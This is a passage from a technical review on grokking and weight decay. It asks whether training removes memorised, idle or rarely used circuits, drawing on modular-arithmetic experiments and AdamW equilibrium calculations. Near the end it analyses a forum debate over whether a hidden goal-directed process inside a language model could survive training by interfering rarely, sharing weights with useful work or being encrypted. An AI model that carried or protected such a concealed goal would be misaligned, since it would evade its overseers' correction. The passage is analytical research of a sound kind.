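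The difficulty is that plain gradient descent increases the margin slowly. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so the margin increases roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a margin of 10 to one of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10 did. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no decay would take about 10^100 steps of gradient descent. Adam is much faster because it scales up small gradients, but this also makes it reach the rounding limit soon.

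The runs of Manir and Rupa roughly test the proposal. If another pressure added to weight decay, the delay should level off as decay becomes weak, and the product of delay and decay should fall towards zero. That product hardly changed between decay settings of 0.001 and 0.0001. Any additional pressure in those networks was therefore probably much weaker than a decay of 0.0001, although three runs per setting are too few to rule out a small one. The additional pressure could be larger under Adam.

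### Higher accuracy without removal

None of this shows that networks trained without weight decay clean up. Suppose that on some unseen pair the stored answers add 5 to the logit of a wrong answer, while the rule adds 3 to the logit of the right one. The network gets the pair wrong. If the rule grows until it adds 10, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 99%. Test accuracy and the weight norm both rise, but the stored answers are exactly as strong as before.

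To tell removal from being outgrown, an experimenter has to measure the stored answers themselves. The studies without weight decay mostly tracked other things:

| Study | Result without weight decay | Main quantities tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, no regularisation | No grokking | Loss, including excluded loss |
| Nanda and colleagues, dropout | Grokked at two of three dropout rates | Test loss, structure of the finished weights |
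| Liu and colleagues | 100% test accuracy after 500,000 steps | Accuracy, gradients, norms |
| Prieto and colleagues | Grokked with StableMax | Accuracy, norm, rounding errors |
| Kumar and colleagues | Grokked with squared error | Loss, norm, fit between features and task |
| *When Data Falls Short* | Grokked with distillation | Accuracy, norm |
| Barron and colleagues | 85% test accuracy | Accuracy, margins |

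Excluded loss is the only measure here designed to show whether the stored answers still suffice on their own. Nanda and colleagues applied it to a run without weight decay, but that run never grokked. Applying it to a network that had grokked without decay would be a simple way to settle the question. A high value would be evidence of cleanup without decay, while a low value would mean that the stored answers remained and the rule had only become stronger than them.

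The dropout runs come closest to an answer. Networks trained with 50% dropout got more than 99.95% of the test pairs right, but their embedding weights were far less concentrated in a few frequencies than those of networks trained with weight decay. Their Gini coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.26, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 in five networks that learned addition modulo 109 with decay. Nanda and colleagues give two reasons for the difference: the dropout networks may have needed more training, and dropout encourages a network to keep redundant copies of its computation. The dropout networks generalised almost perfectly without the concentration that marks cleanup in the clock network. But some of the spread may be redundant copies of the rule and not stored answers, so the comparison does not show whether the networks kept their memorised answers.

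### What this means for the other two views

Grokking without weight decay is largely irrelevant to the erosion view, which rests on what decay does to weights that receive no gradient. If networks trained without decay lose their stored answers, the gradient must have removed them, which it can do only because they affect the training outputs. Idle machinery with its own weights receives no gradient, so this process would leave it in place. Cleanup without decay would therefore give less reason to expect hidden machinery to disappear.

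This evidence weakens the substitution view more, because circuit efficiency was meant to explain why grokking happens. Its supporters can no longer claim that a falling norm is necessary, and they need a second source of pressure that nobody has measured. The view's evidence from networks trained with decay is unaffected, including ungrokking, which none of the accounts without decay predicts. But if the rule can outgrow the stored answers, a more efficient circuit for the same inputs does not guarantee that the old one is removed. Something must also penalize keeping the old circuit, and decay is the only such pressure that these experiments have clearly shown.

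## What happens to memorised exceptions that no cheaper circuit can cover

In ordinary grokking, the rule gives the right answer for every training pair, so it can replace every memorised answer. Experimenters can prevent this for some pairs by giving them wrong labels. For example, 60 + 70 is 33 on a 97-hour clock, but if the training label is 5, the network can fit it only by memorising it. If the substitution view is right, the network should keep this exception, because no cheaper circuit produces that label. If the erosion view is right, strong enough weight decay should gradually remove it, because only one training example supports it. The theorem of Varma and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the circuits give identical outputs on the training inputs.

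### Finding the neurons that memorise

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. The network had 500 neurons, each of which squared its input. They trained it on half the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, after replacing the labels of 35% of those pairs with random numbers. They used squared-error loss and AdamW for 2,000 steps.

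Without weight decay, the network learned both the rule and about 1,650 exceptions to it. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, wrong labels included, and on unseen pairs. Doshi and colleagues call this coexistence.

They could tell which neurons did which job because this kind of network has a known exact solution, in which each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. They identified such neurons with the inverse participation ratio. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answers, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave in a list. The ratio is the sum of the fourth powers of these strengths, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It equals 1/n for a list made of n equally strong waves, so a high ratio means that a few waves dominate. A neuron's score is the average ratio over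 its three lists.

In the coexistence network, the scores fell into two clusters. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, the network lost the rule but still gave the wrong labels it had memorised.

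The low-scoring neurons also help to cancel small errors that the rule's neurons leave in the logits. Deleting the low-scoring neurons can therefore raise the loss on unseen pairs even when accuracy does not change.

### Partial and full inversion

Adding weight decay changed what the network did with the wrong labels:

| Weight decay | Shrinkage per step | Wrongly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
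|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | memorised | nearly 100% right |
| 5 | 5% | some memorised, true answer for the rest | nearly 100% right |
| 15 | 15% | true answer for nearly all | 100% right |
| 20 | 20% | lost | 100% right at first, then chance |

These are extreme settings, compared with 0.1% per step in the clock network.

At a weight decay of 15, test accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy ended at about 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. Doshi and colleagues call this full inversion, because test accuracy is usually lower than training accuracy. At a weight decay of 5, the inversion was partial. For a pair mislabelled in training, such as 60 + 70 = 5, the fully inverted network gives the correct answer, 33.

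With regularisation, the network reached high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs before its training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%. It had therefore fitted the exceptions before it lost them. Fitting them reduced the training loss, and the rule contradicted their labels, so their removal is hard to reconcile with the claim that a circuit is removed only when another circuit does the same job.

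The network may have kept some of the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues count a run as full inversion if training accuracy ends below 70%, so a network in that category could still reproduce about one in seven wrong labels. At every decay strength, the logits for wrongly labelled pairs had two peaks, one at the true answer and one at the wrong label. The wrong label's peak was higher without decay, about equal to the other at a decay of 5, and much lower at 15.

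Deleting neurons from the inverted networks shows whether the exceptions are gone or the rule outweighs them. At a decay of 5, deleting the rule's neurons raised accuracy on the wrong labels, so the network still stored answers that it no longer gave. At a decay of 15, the same deletion raised that accuracy very little.

### Dropout and BatchNorm

Dropout had a similar effect on this network. At higher dropout rates, fewer low-scoring neurons remained and the network corrected more of the wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the rule survives the loss of random neurons because a 500-neuron network can give several neurons the same frequency, while stored answers lack this redundancy. In a one-layer transformer and a three-layer network, however, only weight decay produced full inversion.

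BatchNorm rescales each neuron's activity over the current batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned factor. One network with BatchNorm was trained on 65% of the table, with 20% of the labels wrong. It gave true answers for the wrongly labelled pairs, but the neurons that had memorised the wrong labels were still there after training. The network had learned small factors for them and larger ones for the rule's neurons.

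Smaller training batches also strengthened inversion without any normalisation or weight decay, so BatchNorm was not the only cause. With enough training data, partial inversion appeared even in full-batch training without regularisation. Inversion alone therefore does not prove that decay removed a circuit. The evidence for removal comes from the runs with strong decay, where few memorising neurons remained and deleting the rule did not bring the exceptions back.

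### Exceptions without neurons of their own

The clean split into two groups of neurons may be particular to that network. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* used addition modulo 113, cross-entropy loss and the more common ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The networks had up to about 4,100 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong.

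The study separated the rule from the exceptions by frequency. For each neuron, it found the strongest frequency in the output weights, kept that frequency in all three lists of weights, and deleted the rest. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the filtered network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, while the complete network did badly. The deleted part, run on its own, still fitted most of the wrong labels but hardly generalised. The complete network had therefore learned the rule, but memorised answers interfered with it on unseen pairs.

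Keeping only the neurons that contributed most to generalisation improved test accuracy far less than filtering the frequencies of the full network did. The rule was spread across many neurons that also held parts of the exceptions. The network of He and colleagues mixed the rule and the exceptions in a similar way.

The frequency filter requires knowing beforehand how the task works, and its two parts do not add up exactly to the original network. It also separated the parts less cleanly in a transformer, where keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer reduced accuracy on wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 76.8% to 87.8%.

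Memorised exceptions can even depend on the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the network gave the true first digit for almost all of these wrong sums too, and it began to memorise the wrong digits only after step 5,000. In the finished network, an intermediate layer still favoured the true digit in about half of these cases, and the next layer replaced it with the memorised one.

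In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" When Du and colleagues erased its internal representation of the mentor, it also became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, even though it could in principle have stored these without working out who the mentor was. An exception of this kind is a correction to the rule's output, so keeping it requires only enough weight to make the correction.

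### Fitted data that decay erases

At a weight decay of 20, the network of Doshi and colleagues lost the rule as well. It first went through full inversion, with 100% test accuracy, then fell to random guessing on both training and unseen pairs as its weights shrank towards zero. They call this forgetting, and saw it only in networks that had grokked, were trained with adaptive optimizers, and used activation functions that, like squaring, have no linear part. As a heuristic explanation, they suggest that gradients near the rule depend on a higher power of the weights than they do elsewhere, so once the weights begin to shrink, the gradients that should rebuild them would shrink faster.

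*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also uses the word "forgetting", but for a slightly different outcome. In its 7,560 runs, each network trained on 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 steps, with only correct labels. A run counted as forgetting if its training accuracy passed 90% but ended below that. In the example run, training accuracy peaked at 94.8% and ended at 20.4%, where chance is about 4%.

Every training pair in that run followed the rule, so a general circuit could have replaced all the stored answers, but the final training accuracy shows that most were lost without a replacement. Weight decay removed a fit that was still useful. This is evidence against the claim that removal always requires a substitute, though the category is broad enough to include a run that ended at 89% training accuracy.

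The study's theory explains why decay can do this. It assumes squared-error loss, coupled decay and, for the first stage of training, features that have not yet changed. Call K the strength with which the current features can express some part of the correct output. In a two-layer network, training then leaves

2λ / (K + 2λ)

of that part unfitted, where λ is the decay strength, rescaled to match the loss. If K is 18 times λ, the network misses 10% of that part. If K is only twice λ, it misses half. The theory also covers what happens as the features change. A direction in which the network has nothing to fit shrinks to zero, while one that helps to fit the data settles at a positive strength that falls as decay rises.

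*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* estimated two limits on decay by fitting curves to the boundaries between outcomes in the sweep, not by measuring the circuits directly. Above about 0.0007, the rule could no longer become strong enough to generalise, and above about 0.0008, the network could no longer hold its fit to the training data. The example of forgetting was above both limits, with a decay of about 0.0012.

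### Weighing the loss saved against the norm spent

These results suggest a simple rule: a circuit stays as long as the loss it saves exceeds the cost of its norm. For coupled decay, a circuit is worth keeping if

loss without it − loss with it > (λ/2) × (squared norm with it − squared norm without it),

where the rest of the network has adjusted in both cases. This follows directly from the quantity that training minimises. A substitute affects only the left side, because once another circuit gives the same answer, deleting the first one raises the loss by less.

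To see how large this effect is, suppose there are 113 possible answers and the rule, if the network has it, gives the true answer a logit of 8 and the others 0. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on a single pair if the network has not stored its answer, which is the most that storing the answer could reduce the loss.

| Training label | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.73 | 0.04 |
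| Wrong | 4.73 | 8.04 |

Once the network has learned the rule, memorising an answer that the rule already gets right barely reduces the training loss. Memorising an exception reduces the loss more than it did before, because the rule now confidently predicts an answer that differs from the training label. Storing the exception also takes larger weights than before, because its logit has to exceed the rule's.

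Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, provide a test with coupled decay and cross-entropy loss. They trained a network with 2,000 neurons on 80% of the table for addition modulo 113, with 10% wrong labels. It had four outcomes:

- Without decay, it fitted all the training labels and failed on unseen pairs.
- At 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and generalised.
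- At 0.0005, it generalised but forgot the wrong labels.
- At 0.001, it did not converge.

The loss is an average over about 10,200 training pairs, so an exception that lowers the loss on its own pair by 8.04 lowers the average by about 0.0008. At a decay of 0.0001, it is worth keeping if it adds less than about 16 to the squared norm, and at 0.0005 the limit is about 3. A typical exception in this network would therefore have added between 3 and 16 to the squared norm. This estimate is rough because it assumes a logit of 8 at both settings and a network close to the best solution.

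By contrast, to be kept at the weaker setting, a stored correct answer would have to add less than about 0.07 to the weight-decay penalty. Redundant answers should therefore disappear at much weaker decay than exceptions. Over a wide range of decay strengths, a network drops only the answers that have a substitute, as the substitution view predicts. Stronger decay also removes exceptions, which have no substitute.

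*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies the same trade-off in models simple enough to solve mathematically. Some training examples follow a rule, and the rest are "facts" with random labels, which the model has to memorise. The models learn only how to weight fixed features, so the sum of loss and norm penalty has a single minimum, and the order of learning cannot affect the final solution. A positive penalty can still improve learning of the rule while making recall of the facts worse. Exceptions can therefore be lost because fitting them would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, without one circuit displacing another during training.

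However, the weight norm needed to memorise an exception depends on the network. Wider networks can produce larger margins for the same norm, so they can fit exceptions with less of it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that the stronger the decay, the more neurons a network needed before it could fit the wrong labels. Farné and colleagues found that deeper networks, which learn their own features, largely avoided the trade-off on a task based on photographs. The kind of decay also matters. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tested a form that favours weight matrices with few independent directions. On images of handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, test accuracy was almost 18 percentage points higher than with ordinary decay, and the network memorised fewer wrong labels.

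The rule describes the best solution, which training may not reach, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped network. The inequality also holds only loosely under AdamW, which Doshi and colleagues used, because AdamW's decay is not part of the loss. Wang and colleagues needed about a thousand times as much decay under AdamW as under Adam with coupled decay to get similar results.

### Whether converting a neuron removes a circuit

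Doshi and colleagues describe weight decay and dropout as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. A defender of the substitution view could object that training put these neurons to better use rather than removing them. Inversion would then be weak evidence about what happens to machinery that has no other use.

They compared the scores of all neurons in finished networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, and did not follow single neurons through training, so their data do not establish that individual neurons changed function. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same number does not change its score, so a neuron whose weights have shrunk almost to zero counts as much in the comparison as one that contributes most to the output.

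Wang and colleagues tracked the size of neurons in their network and found that most shrank towards zero while a few grew. All the neurons that grew had a strongly dominant frequency, and they grew mainly because of correctly labelled pairs. Merrill and colleagues' parity network lost most of its neurons in the same way. Conversion is therefore not the only way a network loses stored answers, and in some networks it may not be the main one.

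Even where neurons change function, the stored answers can still be lost. In the network with a decay of 15, deleting the rule's neurons restored few of the wrong labels, so the computation that had produced them no longer worked.

Part of the objection still holds. The gradient can reshape memorising neurons into something more useful because they respond to training examples, but weight decay can only shrink a neuron that no training input activates. The circuits that memorised wrong labels in these experiments were all in use during training, so their disappearance shows that a circuit can be lost without a substitute when the training loss supports it too weakly. The experiments do not test circuits that the training loss does not support at all.

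## What optimizers do to idle and rarely used weights

The wrong labels in the experiments with exceptions always produced a gradient, because the network had to fit them. Idle weights get no gradient, and rarely used weights get little. The erosion view and the extended theory of circuit efficiency both imply that idle weights should shrink towards zero, but these theoretical arguments need checking against real networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Pascal Sager and colleagues come closest to this by counting the neurons that a network stops using while it groks and testing what determines which ones it drops.

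### Neurons that fall out of use

Sager and colleagues taught addition modulo 31 to a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which they trained on 60% of the 961 pairs. They used Adam with coupled weight decay and set both the learning rate and the decay to 0.001. The network fitted its training pairs by epoch 100 and passed 95% accuracy on unseen pairs between epochs 1,250 and 1,500.

A neuron can affect the output only through its outgoing weights, so they measured the norm of those weights for every neuron in the first hidden layer. They call a neuron nearly unused if its norm is below a tenth of the layer's average. They also calculated an effective number of neurons,

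(sum of the norms)² / (sum of the squared norms),

which equals 256 if all the norms are the same and 100 if 100 neurons have equal norms and the rest have none.

When the network had just fitted its training pairs, the effective number of neurons was about 255. It fell during the long delay before test accuracy rose, so the network dropped neurons while it was building the rule. After grokking, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. The effective number then changed little, even when training continued to 200,000 epochs.

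The networks did not need the dropped neurons for addition. When Sager and colleagues set every weight of the nearly unused neurons to zero in five networks, removing between 75 and 96 neurons, test accuracy stayed at 99.6%.

### The ratio of gradient to decay

Much of this is due to Adam. With coupled weight decay, Adam rescales the sum of the gradient and the decay term, so its steps are about the same size whether that sum is large or small. A neuron whose gradient is tiny compared with its decay term therefore still gets a full-sized step, which mostly shrinks its weights.

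By a rough calculation, an idle weight of 0.1, with no gradient, would lose most of its size in a few hundred steps under Adam with coupled decay at the settings above, once Adam's record of earlier gradients has faded. Under AdamW, with the same learning rate and nominal decay, the weight would take about 690,000 steps to halve.

To test whether weak gradients were the cause, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that it had the same size for every neuron, without changing its direction. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

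Equalising the gradients changes two things at once, because a neuron with a larger gradient also has a larger gradient relative to its decay. Four versions of the experiment separate them:

| Gradient | Decay term | Effective neurons | Nearly unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | As usual | 155 | 84 |
| Equalised | As usual | 254 | 0 |
| As computed | Reduced for neurons with small gradients, raised for the others | 254 | 0 |
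| Equalised | Rescaled by the same factor as the gradient | 147 | 92 |

Changing only the decay produced the full effect, while equalising the gradients and keeping each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay had no effect. Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to any part of its update that does not come from the gradient.

Coupled decay is one such part. Another is ε, the tiny constant Adam adds to the number it divides by to avoid dividing by zero. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons that Sager and colleagues trained with AdamW, the gradients eventually became so small that ε was far larger than the running measure of their size. Adam then no longer scaled small gradients up to full-sized steps, so weight decay outweighed the gradient updates and the network concentrated its computation in fewer neurons. A third case is a trainable scale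 factor on each neuron that is itself subject to decay. Adding these factors to the first layer left 231 of its 256 neurons nearly unused.

Neurons fall out of use only if the same ones keep getting small gradients. When Sager and colleagues kept the sizes of the gradients but assigned them to randomly chosen neurons at every step, nearly all the neurons stayed in use.

These results fit neither the erosion view nor the substitution view neatly. The 84 neurons were lost because other neurons received stronger gradients, which looks like erosion of weakly supported weights. But the remaining neurons covered the same inputs, so they also substituted for the lost ones. The network with 154 effective neurons and the one with 254 had the same parameter norm and the same margin to within about 3%, so circuit efficiency gives little reason to favor either one. The outcome resulted from how the optimizer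 balanced each neuron's gradient against its decay.

### Weight in directions that do not affect the training outputs

A weight can be in use while some combination of weights is idle, as in Muşat's two-weight adder. Sager and colleagues measured how much weight their networks held in such combinations. They considered all the directions in which a small change to the weights leaves every logit on every training pair unchanged, to a first approximation. These directions form a null space, and the null-space norm is the length of the part of the weight vector that lies in it.

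The null space contains at least four fifths of all weight directions, because the network has about 90,000 weights and only about 17,900 training logits (577 pairs with 31 logits each). Changing the weights along these directions does not change the training outputs. With random starting weights, the null-space norm was 29.9.

They then compared nine ways of training, with three runs each, and all 27 runs fitted the training pairs. Some used ordinary backpropagation, and others replaced the true gradient with a substitute, such as an error signal sent back through fixed random matrices, or only the sign of each gradient. The average null-space norm ended between 5.3 and 8.5 in the five configurations that grokked, and between 26 and 135 in the four that only memorised. With ordinary backpropagation and Adam it was 5.9, out of a total norm of about 26, so about 5% of the squared norm lay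 in directions that did not affect the training outputs.

The proposed reason, as with Muşat's slow drift, is that the true gradient has no component in these directions, so weight decay acts there unopposed. A signal other than the true gradient can have such a component, and can hold in place weight that doesn't help fit the training data. If that component is constant with size b, and the null space stays fixed, the weight settles at b/λ.

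A similar effect occurs in language models. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, altered the gradient of one attention matrix in a 17.65-million-parameter model. The norm of that matrix has no effect on the model's output, but the altered gradient kept pushing it to grow. Under AdamW it settled at a larger value, while the norm of a neighbouring matrix with an unaltered gradient stayed essentially the same.

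The null-space norm is good evidence that weight decay shrinks the components of the weights that don't affect the loss. It is weaker evidence about unused circuits, because the norm can also fall when the network switches from stored answers to the general rule. Sager and colleagues say that the norm does not count unnecessary neurons.

The null-space norm also does not predict grokking within a single training method. With backpropagation and a decay of 0.0001, all five runs grokked even though their norm at epoch 300 was 31, higher than in some of the runs that memorised. With a decay of 0.01, the norm fell to 1.7 by epoch 750, but the networks never fitted their training pairs.

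It also does not reach zero in the networks that grok. The null space shifts as the weights change, so a combination of weights that was idle at one step may matter at the next. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can move the weights in directions where the gradient has no component.

### The same condition in a small language model

Sager and colleagues repeated the comparison on a transformer with about 30 million parameters, which they trained on 393 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple children's stories. They applied the same criterion to the 1,536 neurons in each of its six blocks:

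| Training | Nearly unused neurons | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, coupled decay | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| Adam, coupled decay balanced against each neuron's gradient | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| AdamW, decay 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.330 |

With coupled decay, about half the neurons in the first two blocks ended up nearly unused. Balancing the decay kept almost all of them in use and lowered the loss on unseen text in every run. The neurons that coupled decay removed could therefore have been useful, but training dropped them because their gradients were small.

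The AdamW figure does not prove that AdamW leaves idle weights intact. Nearly every neuron in a language model responds to some of the text in every batch, so these neurons were at least weakly used. The run was also short. If the learning rate followed the same schedule as in the coupled runs, a weight with no gradient would have kept about 9% of its starting size after the 24,000 steps, so a neuron that was idle from the beginning would only just have met the criterion for "nearly unused".

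The comparison does show that weakly used computation has a much better chance under AdamW, which is the more relevant case for language models.

### Small weights are not deleted weights

Neurons that have faded can come back. Sager and colleagues took networks that had grokked addition with ordinary gradients, switched them to equalised gradients and continued training on the same pairs. Within 300 epochs the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to more than 240, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Switching from equalised to ordinary gradients had a much slower effect: after 30,000 epochs, the network had lost only about a quarter of its effective neurons and was still losing them.

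The faded neurons also helped the network learn subtraction after addition. Networks were trained on subtraction until they reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. Ordinary networks that had already learned addition, and had many nearly unused neurons, took 640 epochs on average. Networks trained from scratch took 1,410, and those that had learned addition with equalised gradients took 1,540.

To test whether the nearly unused neurons were responsible for the ordinary network's advantage, Sager and colleagues deleted them before retraining it. In these runs, the network then took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652, so the deleted neurons accounted for about two thirds of its advantage over the network with equalised gradients. Training can build up a neuron with tiny weights because it still receives a gradient, but a deleted neuron has all its weights at zero, so it never activates,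 receives no gradient and cannot return.

The advantage was narrow. Removing the faded neurons made no difference on (a + b + 7) modulo 31, which needs no new features in the hidden layers. On multiplication, which uses different frequencies, every network that had first learned addition was slower than one trained from scratch.

The experiment gives mixed evidence about whether hidden circuits could become active again. Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero without reaching it, so a circuit that has lost its influence on the output could recover quickly if later training gave it a gradient. But Sager and colleagues showed only that faded neurons could take on new functions, not that they retained their old ones. They report that neurons lose their outgoing weights first, so a fading neuron may go on detecting something for a while after it has stopped passing the result on. They did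 not test whether it could resume its old function, or how soon.

### How large a weight can rare use hold?

Rarely used computation lies between these cases because it receives a gradient on only a few training steps. The estimate below gives the largest weight that such a gradient can maintain against decay. It is derived from the update rules and is not a published result.

Suppose that a weight receives a gradient of constant size g on a fraction p of the steps, always pushing it away from zero, and no gradient on the others. Under plain gradient descent, the push adds η × p × g per step on average, and decay removes η × λ × weight. The two balance when

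weight = p × g / λ.

The learning rate cancels. A push that comes a hundred times less often holds a weight a hundred times smaller.

AdamW keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of its square. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the update rule without its start-up correction. At each step, the optimizer multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts η × m/√v. With Adam's usual constants, m averages over roughly the last 10 steps and v over roughly the last 1,000.

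- If the gradient comes more often than once in 1,000 steps, m averages p × g and v averages p × g². Their ratio m/√v is √p, whatever the size of g, so the weight settles at about √p / λ.
- If it comes less often, v has mostly faded by the time the next gradient arrives. That gradient resets v to a thousandth of g², so the optimizer divides it by only 0.032 × g. Each visit then moves the weight by about 32η in total, again whatever the size of g, and the weight settles at about 32p / λ.

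With a decay of 0.1, this gives:

| Share of steps with a gradient | Largest weight under AdamW | Compared with a push on every step: AdamW | Compared with a push on every step: plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

For comparison, a common initialization gives weights entering a layer from 256 neurons a typical size of 0.09. The bound stays above that if the gradient comes at least once in about 3,600 steps, so decay of this strength need not shrink even a weight used that rarely below an ordinary size. The bound is inversely proportional to the decay, so at the clock network's setting of 1, every figure in the second column would be ten times smaller.

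The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal.

This estimate assumes that training lasts long enough to reach the balance and that the learning rate is constant. For the rarest gradients, the balance is only an average. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets a nonzero gradient once every 100,000 steps jumps to about 0.03, then decays almost to nothing before the next one. For most of that time it is much smaller than 0.003.

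It assumes that the gradient is large enough to make ε negligible. Where ε dominates, as in the wide transformer above, the size of the gradient matters again and the weight ends up smaller.

It also assumes that no other example disturbs the weight. In practice, other examples usually do, and their gradients increase v, so the optimizer divides the rare push by a larger number. If these disturbances have typical size s, have no consistent direction, and dominate v, the rare push can hold only about p × g / (s × λ). The disturbances also make the weight wander at random over a range of about √(η / 2λ), which is 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. Noise therefore shrinks the part of a weight that rare use maintains and can hide it, even though the weight itself may not look small. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives a related result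 for whole weight matrices, whose norm settles at a value that depends on update size and decay strength.

Finally, the bound applies to each weight separately, and a circuit can use many weights. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each through a weight of 0.003, receives a signal of 3. A wide network could in principle keep a rarely used computation by spreading it across many small weights, although every layer the signal passes through would have to do the same.

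The fraction p also counts training steps, and a step in language-model training covers many examples. The small language model of Sager and colleagues used 64 sequences of 256 tokens per step, or 16,384 tokens. A computation that helps with one token in 100,000 would receive a gradient on about 15% of its steps. It would receive one on only one step in 100,000 if it helped once in 1.6 billion tokens, four times the length of the whole run. A computation that the training text uses with some regularity would therefore receive gradients often enough, but each token's gradient is averaged with those of 16,383 others. If the resulting push were a hundredth of the size of the typical disturbance, it would maintain a weight of about 0.015, well inside the range of random wandering.

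### Rare interference, spare neurons and shared parts

These numbers are relevant to a dispute in the comments under *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a 2023 forum post about language models. The post argues that training has shaped every part of such a model to predict the next token, and that any goals belong to the characters it imitates. According to a footnote, the model is unlikely to contain a separate goal-directed process that makes its output deviate from prediction, at least when a single optimization process trains it on fixed data.

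A critic in the comments supposed that such a process did exist and had the goal of making paperclips. The critic argued that once it interfered with the output only very rarely, the gradient against it would be very small. In the critic's view, the only other reason for training to remove it would be to free some neurons, and a large network has plenty to spare. The parts that pursue paperclips might also do useful work. A defender of the post replied that gradient descent adjusts every weight, regardless of how people divide the network into parts, and would be unlikely to leave some of it unused.

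On the first point, the critic is wrong about the incentives, because interference that makes predictions worse creates a gradient for removing the machinery that causes it. But the critic is right about plain gradient descent, which would take a very long time to remove machinery that interferes on only one step in 100,000. AdamW partly compensates for small gradients, unless noise from other examples swamps them. More importantly, weight decay shrinks the machinery's weights even on steps where it does nothing. The critic's better argument is that training is finite and may not have lasted long enough to remove the machinery. Whether it did depends on the learning rate, the decay and the number of steps, and a short run with weak decay would leave much of an idle circuit in place.

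The defender's claim that gradient descent adjusts every weight also fails for strictly idle weights, which only decay can change.

The critic expected training to leave parts of a network blank, and cited the lottery ticket hypothesis, on which some parts of a network start out close to useful while others only learn not to interfere. The addition networks support this, since about a third of the neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused without reducing accuracy. But a blank neuron is one whose weights have shrunk. A neuron that runs a hidden computation needs weights large enough to do so, and AdamW decays those weights just as strongly when the neighboring neurons are empty and nothing else is competing for the neuron.

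The critic's strongest argument is that a hidden process may share weights with useful work. The limit for a rarely used weight applies only if no other computation uses it. If useful work gives the same weight a steady gradient on every step, the limit at a decay of 0.1 rises from 0.003 to 10, which is too high to matter in practice. Decay could then weaken the hidden process only through weights that nothing else uses, or by rearranging the shared weights so that they still did the useful work but no longer supported the hidden process.

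The critic gave an extreme example in which small steps could not produce such a rearrangement. Suppose the network simulated a computer chip running encrypted code, with the useful program and the hidden goal encrypted together. Any small change to the weights would ruin both. The defender replied that the network would probably start to memorise the cases in which the encrypted program failed, so the arrangement might not be a true local optimum. The defender conceded that an underlying goal could persist if it ever came to exist, but still doubted that one would.

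The concession fits the evidence on what weight decay can do, though the example is far from anything researchers have found in a trained network. The critic offered it only to prove that local changes cannot repair some computations, and agreed that training was unlikely to produce such a computation. Ordinary networks have many more ways to change without affecting their training outputs. In the small addition network, the weights can do so in at least four fifths of all directions. The protection a hidden process would get from sharing weights therefore depends on how many weights it has to itself, and nobody has measured that for a goal inside a language model.

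## Whether language models lose the computation they do not use

Almost all the evidence so far comes from networks that learned arithmetic, while the worry about hidden computation concerns language models. A language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining differs from the grokking experiments in several ways, some of which may make cleanup more likely and others less likely.

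### One pass over the data

The clock network was trained on the same 3,830 pairs 40,000 times. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of language models, describes a single pass over about 5.9 trillion tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on repeated data worked best with stronger weight decay, as high as 1.6 in a model with 30 million parameters.

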